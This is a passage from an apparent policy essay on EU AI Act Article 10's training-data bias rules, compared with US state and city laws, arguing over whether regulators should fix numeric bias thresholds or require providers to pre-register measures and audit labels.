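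Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits only intentional discrimination, but lets the attorney general demand a general description of the data used to train a system.

The 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act was the closest to Article 10. It would have required developers of high-risk systems to document how they examined their data sources for suitability and possible biases. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so it is better evidence of what a state might require than of a settled duty.

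New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, but they need not examine its training data.

### Whether the law should set thresholds

Article 10 does not specify a measure of bias or set an acceptable level. Ceccon and colleagues argue that such rules gain flexibility but leave developers unsure what evidence would satisfy a regulator. Napolitano worries that companies can settle the question in their own favor because transparency and oversight are limited. The official scope of the draft bias standard partly supports this concern. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", although the people most affected by a system are neither its provider nor its deployer.

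Favier and colleagues cite legal scholars who think the legal definition of discrimination cannot be given a strict mathematical reading. Regulators can act without a threshold. Napolitano describes how equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, after an outside investigation revealed a gender gap in who saw them. But those decisions came after the system was in use, whereas Article 10 is meant to prevent harm earlier.

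A fixed legal limit on gaps between groups would give wrong answers. If the law allowed a gap of at most 5 points between groups' label rates, German Credit, with its 15-point gap between age groups, would fail. The bank's own loans, with a gap of about 4 points under the same assumptions, would pass, although the only difference is how many bad loans the compilers included. A limit on prediction gaps has a similar problem, since Smart Check's original model favored a different group depending on the measure.

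These examples are good reasons not to set one limit for every dataset, but they do not justify leaving the method unspecified. A standard could require each provider to choose a measure and a limit before seeing the results, explain the choice, and report the other common measures. It could require experts to re-examine a sample of labels from each group and publish the error rates with their margins of error. Where earlier decisions determined who has a label, it could require the dataset to include some cases chosen at random. Amsterdam took the first of these steps, and because it kept measuring during the pilot, it found that its correction had failed.
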